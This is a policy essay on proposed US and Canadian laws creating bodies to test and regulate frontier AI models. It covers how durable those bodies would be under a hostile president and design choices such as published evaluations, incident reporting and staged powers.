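Canada's government introduced an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a larger bill on privacy. It would have let a minister appoint an official from the minister's own department as AI and Data Commissioner, to help enforce rules on high-impact systems. Critics objected that the commissioner would work for the minister responsible for promoting the industry. The bill was still in committee in January 2025 and lapsed when the parliamentary session ended at the request of the prime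 minister, Justin Trudeau.

The proposal for a commissioner failed without anyone having to vote it down. Meanwhile, Canada had opened an AI Safety Institute by executive decision, about seven months after the government announced C$50 million over five years for it. The statute might have created a more durable body, but two and a half years of work on it had produced nothing.

### Four American proposals

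The smallest of the American proposals would put the Commerce Department's testing centre into law under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation (CAISI). Roll Call reported that the House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the ceiling for 2026, and would cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the money insufficient and offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and remove the cap, but he withdrew both. Even if the bill passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

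A draft of the bill published by the House Science Committee (2026) lets the Commerce Secretary study whether the centre should become a separate agency, and advise Congress on its powers and funding. A secretary who prefers a small centre can decline to conduct the study. The secretary would probably also choose the director, because a closely related bill described in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) gives the secretary that appointment.

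The other three proposals go much further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

The FRONTIER Act has changed most. It grew out of a June draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The bill they introduced in July had three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The policy newsletter Policy Gradients noted that it would override only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws alone, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. It is unclear whether that change is the reason.

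Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft by two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the Commerce Department's testing centre limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities, and hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders.

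| | CAISI bill | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The centre | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators |
| Condition for release | None | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Power to block a model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Left to other bills | Stand | Stand | Stand |
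| Party backing | Both parties | Democrats so far | Democrats | Two Democrats, one Republican |

All four could lapse, as Canada's bill did, unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027. A bill for an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department lapsed this way after five senators introduced it in December 2024, weeks before the previous Congress ended. Committee approval doesn't guarantee a vote by the full House. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven had received one.

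Sponsors can try again in the new Congress, in which Democrats will have the majority. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is sympathetic and has set out principles that include federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). But until January 2029 a bill needs either President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. Cross-party support therefore matters for creating an oversight body as well as for protecting it, and a bill that only Democrats back will probably not become law before the next president takes office.

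### A hostile president in 2029

Suppose Congress passes all four in 2027, and a president who thinks AI oversight slows American companies takes office on 20 January 2029. This president obeys court orders but lacks the votes to repeal anything.

| Law | The president alone | Only with Congress | What a court could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI bill | Replace the director, pause reports, give sensitive tests to another agency | Repeal the centre or end its funding | Closing the centre by order |
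| Revised FRONTIER Act | Accept lax verifiers, never block a model | End the verification scheme | Refusing to run the scheme at all |
| MONITOR Act | Approve nearly everything, or favour friendly companies | Allow release without approval | Approvals that ignore the evidence |
| SAFE AI Act | Send few evaluators, never block a model, set generous limits | Remove liability and civil penalties | Scrapping safety standards without good reasons |

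Most of the damage would happen in the second column. All of these bodies would sit inside the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. Since the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling, removal protection for the head of a regulator that can block products would almost certainly fail in court. A director who only tests models and publishes the results has a somewhat better claim to protection, because the Court left open the possibility of protecting offices without executive power. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving a body the power to block products and protecting its director from removal.

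Courts would help most where a statute requires something specific. A judge can order an official to publish a report by the date the law sets, and can reject a decision to scrap a rule if the agency doesn't give good reasons. But since a 1985 ruling, American courts have mostly let agencies decide when to enforce, so a judge is unlikely to order a Commerce Secretary to block a particular model. A lawsuit also needs a plaintiff who was harmed by the decision, and a company that escapes a test will not sue.

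The money is less secure than it appears in the table. A 1974 law limits a president's power to withhold money that Congress has approved, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump hold back about $4 billion in foreign aid while a lawsuit continued. A centre with $20 million could easily lose all its staff before a similar case ended.

Unlike the other bills, MONITOR gives companies a reason to want the oversight office staffed. If they cannot release a model without approval, they lose money while the office is empty, unless the law treats silence as consent. Pipeline companies were in a similar position in 2017, when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves gas pipelines, went six months with too few members to vote, and they pressed for new appointments. When the Federal Election Commission, which polices campaign money, lost its quorum in 2025, the politicians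 it might have pursued had no reason to want it back. Companies would likewise have no reason to want an evaluator back if they did not need its approval.

A president could also use the licensing office to hold up models from companies the president dislikes. The Defense Department already tried to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully*, an essay on laws that can survive an unfriendly government. A short list of grounds for refusing a license and a quick appeal to a court would reduce this danger but not remove it.

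Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it becomes law. If it became law after 20 July 2027, the hostile president would take office before most of it applied, and could miss deadlines for a system that nobody had yet used. The secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost at once, but a secretary serving under this president wouldn't use it.

The most durable parts of these laws are those that work without the president. Under the SAFE draft, a person harmed by a model could sue its developer regardless of who was president. Asterisk gives another example, a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. If the Labor Department did not decide a complaint within 180 days, the employee could take it to federal court. Officials could still rush out a bad decision before the deadline, but they could not block the complaint by leaving it undecided. This is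 much the same remedy as a deadline for filling an empty post.

State law matters for the same reason. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the rules that California, New York and Illinois each have on safety plans and incident reports for the most advanced models. If a federal law passed in mid-2027 overrode state laws for three years, it would restrict the states until mid-2030, 18 months into the hostile presidency.

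In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its override of state laws made it harmful on balance. Bullock wanted Congress to fix the draft and then pass it. Companies reply, with some justification, that complying with fifty sets of rules wastes effort. But Congress could spare them much of that effort by letting one report satisfy every state, while still allowing states to enforce their own laws. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that also included an override of state laws, along with the power to block models.

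Asterisk also proposes a technical team at the Federal Trade Commission to help state attorneys general. The commission was a better place for such a team before the Supreme Court let the president dismiss commissioners. A team serving Congress would be safer from the White House, but Congress can defund its own advisers, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

### Who does the testing

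The American bills differ on whether government staff or private firms should test models, and the choice affects who would defend the system later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a response to a plan by OpenAI, argues that required testing is only as strong as the centre's capacity. It adds that with roughly five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry. The House bill's $20 million could employ 80 specialists at an assumed $250,000 each, or 16 for each developer, if the centre spent all of it on them.

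Supporters of private verifiers think the government can't build the science quickly enough. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the necessary tests do not exist yet and that licensing would attract money and talent to invent them. Verification firms would also be an organised group that would lose income if a president dismantled the scheme.

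But these firms might defend their fees more eagerly than strict tests. If developers can choose their verifier, a lenient one gets more work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluations. The July FRONTIER Act would have required Congress's audit office to report annually on whether the verifiers were independent, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill. The president does not control that office, so it could keep reporting after a hostile Commerce Secretary stopped checking the verifiers, but it could not make anyone act on its findings.

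### Designs that seek support as well as law

The campaign for AI regulation has broad support. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, from Public Citizen on the left to the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate asking for binding standards, mandatory independent evaluations and respect for stronger state laws. The letter names no agency to do this work, so its signatories might not object if a government closed the Commerce Department's centre and promised that another office would take over. A few design choices could give such groups a reason to defend a particular body.

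**Published evaluations.** A statute that set a publication date for every result would make a pause like the one in June 2026 plainly unlawful, and the hospitals and insurers that rely on the results would notice it. However, hackers can learn from a report on a model's hacking ability, and companies may share less if they expect embarrassment. Delaying publication by 90 days so that the developer can fix the flaw first addresses much of the first problem, but only compulsory access addresses the second.

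**A duty to reply.** Belgium and Wales require governments to give reasons when they reject certain recommendations. The duty is a small burden and gives journalists something to check. It makes less sense for a centre inside the Commerce Department, because the secretary would be answering a subordinate who can be told what to recommend. Such a centre would do better if developers had to reply to its findings and the secretary had to send both the findings and the replies to Congress. Even then, a skilled official can write reasons that don't commit anyone to anything.

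**Citizens' panels.** Experts can estimate how often a model will help someone who asks about making a weapon, but deciding how much risk to accept is a political judgement, and a panel of ordinary people could advise on it. A proper panel needs months to recruit, inform and hear its members, so it can help set general limits but is too slow for decisions about individual models.

**Incident reporting that serves users.** Most proposals have companies report accidents to the government. The July FRONTIER Act required a report within 72 hours and included a public registry. To win supporters, a body should also take reports from users, investigate them and warn others who rely on the same system. It could receive thousands of trivial complaints, and it would need a workable definition of an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's plan left this definition unsettled.

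There is some evidence that governments give up duties towards the public more readily than duties that inform officials. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, trace American rules on the government's own use of AI. Since 2020 agencies have had to keep lists of the systems they use. A 2024 federal memorandum added duties to notify affected people and to let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the lists and dropped both duties, although it kept a right of appeal.

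Gaikwad and colleagues found that North Carolina agencies have a duty to notify people when AI may affect them, but those people have no right to enforce it. They warn of "legitimacy before protection", in which public lists and plans build trust before anyone can challenge a decision, though they have not yet tested whether this happens. If it does, a body could become popular while doing little for the people who trust it, who might learn this only when something went wrong. A right to complain and get an answer would reduce that risk.

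### Starting small when AI moves quickly

Jones and colleagues advise founders to match an institution's powers to its perceived legitimacy, which suggests starting with limited powers. An evaluator could first gather information, then test models, and gain the power to block them once it had a track record. Companies would have less reason to fight the first law, and legislators could correct mistakes before the body could do much harm.

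Two American bills take this approach. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would begin with a testing programme at the Department of Energy. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress within 360 days, which could include licences or a new agency. A newer bill, described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have the Commerce Department's centre monitor how far AI systems can improve their successors without human help.

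The drawback is the delay. Z.ai released two major models about two months apart in the summer of 2026. At that pace, a company would release nine models in the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect. A body that spends its first two years gathering evidence may be studying systems that nobody uses any more, while those that most need testing are already in use.

The second stage may also never come. Congress can ignore a recommendation, and Moe's work on American agencies suggests that the choices made at the start usually last. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, makes this argument against a draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers, saying that a weak law could use up current political interest in AI and prevent a stronger one. He is right if passing one law makes legislators feel that they have dealt with AI. But if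 tests under the first law produce alarming results every few months, that law could make a stronger one easier to pass.

Congress can reduce the risk by writing the later stages into the first law, so that stronger powers begin automatically unless it votes to stop them. Europe's postponement shows that legislators can move such dates, but a hostile president would need both chambers to agree. The trigger should not depend on the president's appointees. If the stronger powers begin only when the Commerce Secretary declares that models have become dangerous, a hostile secretary can block them by never making the declaration. The trigger could instead be a fixed date, or a set number of serious incidents confirmed by Congress's audit office.
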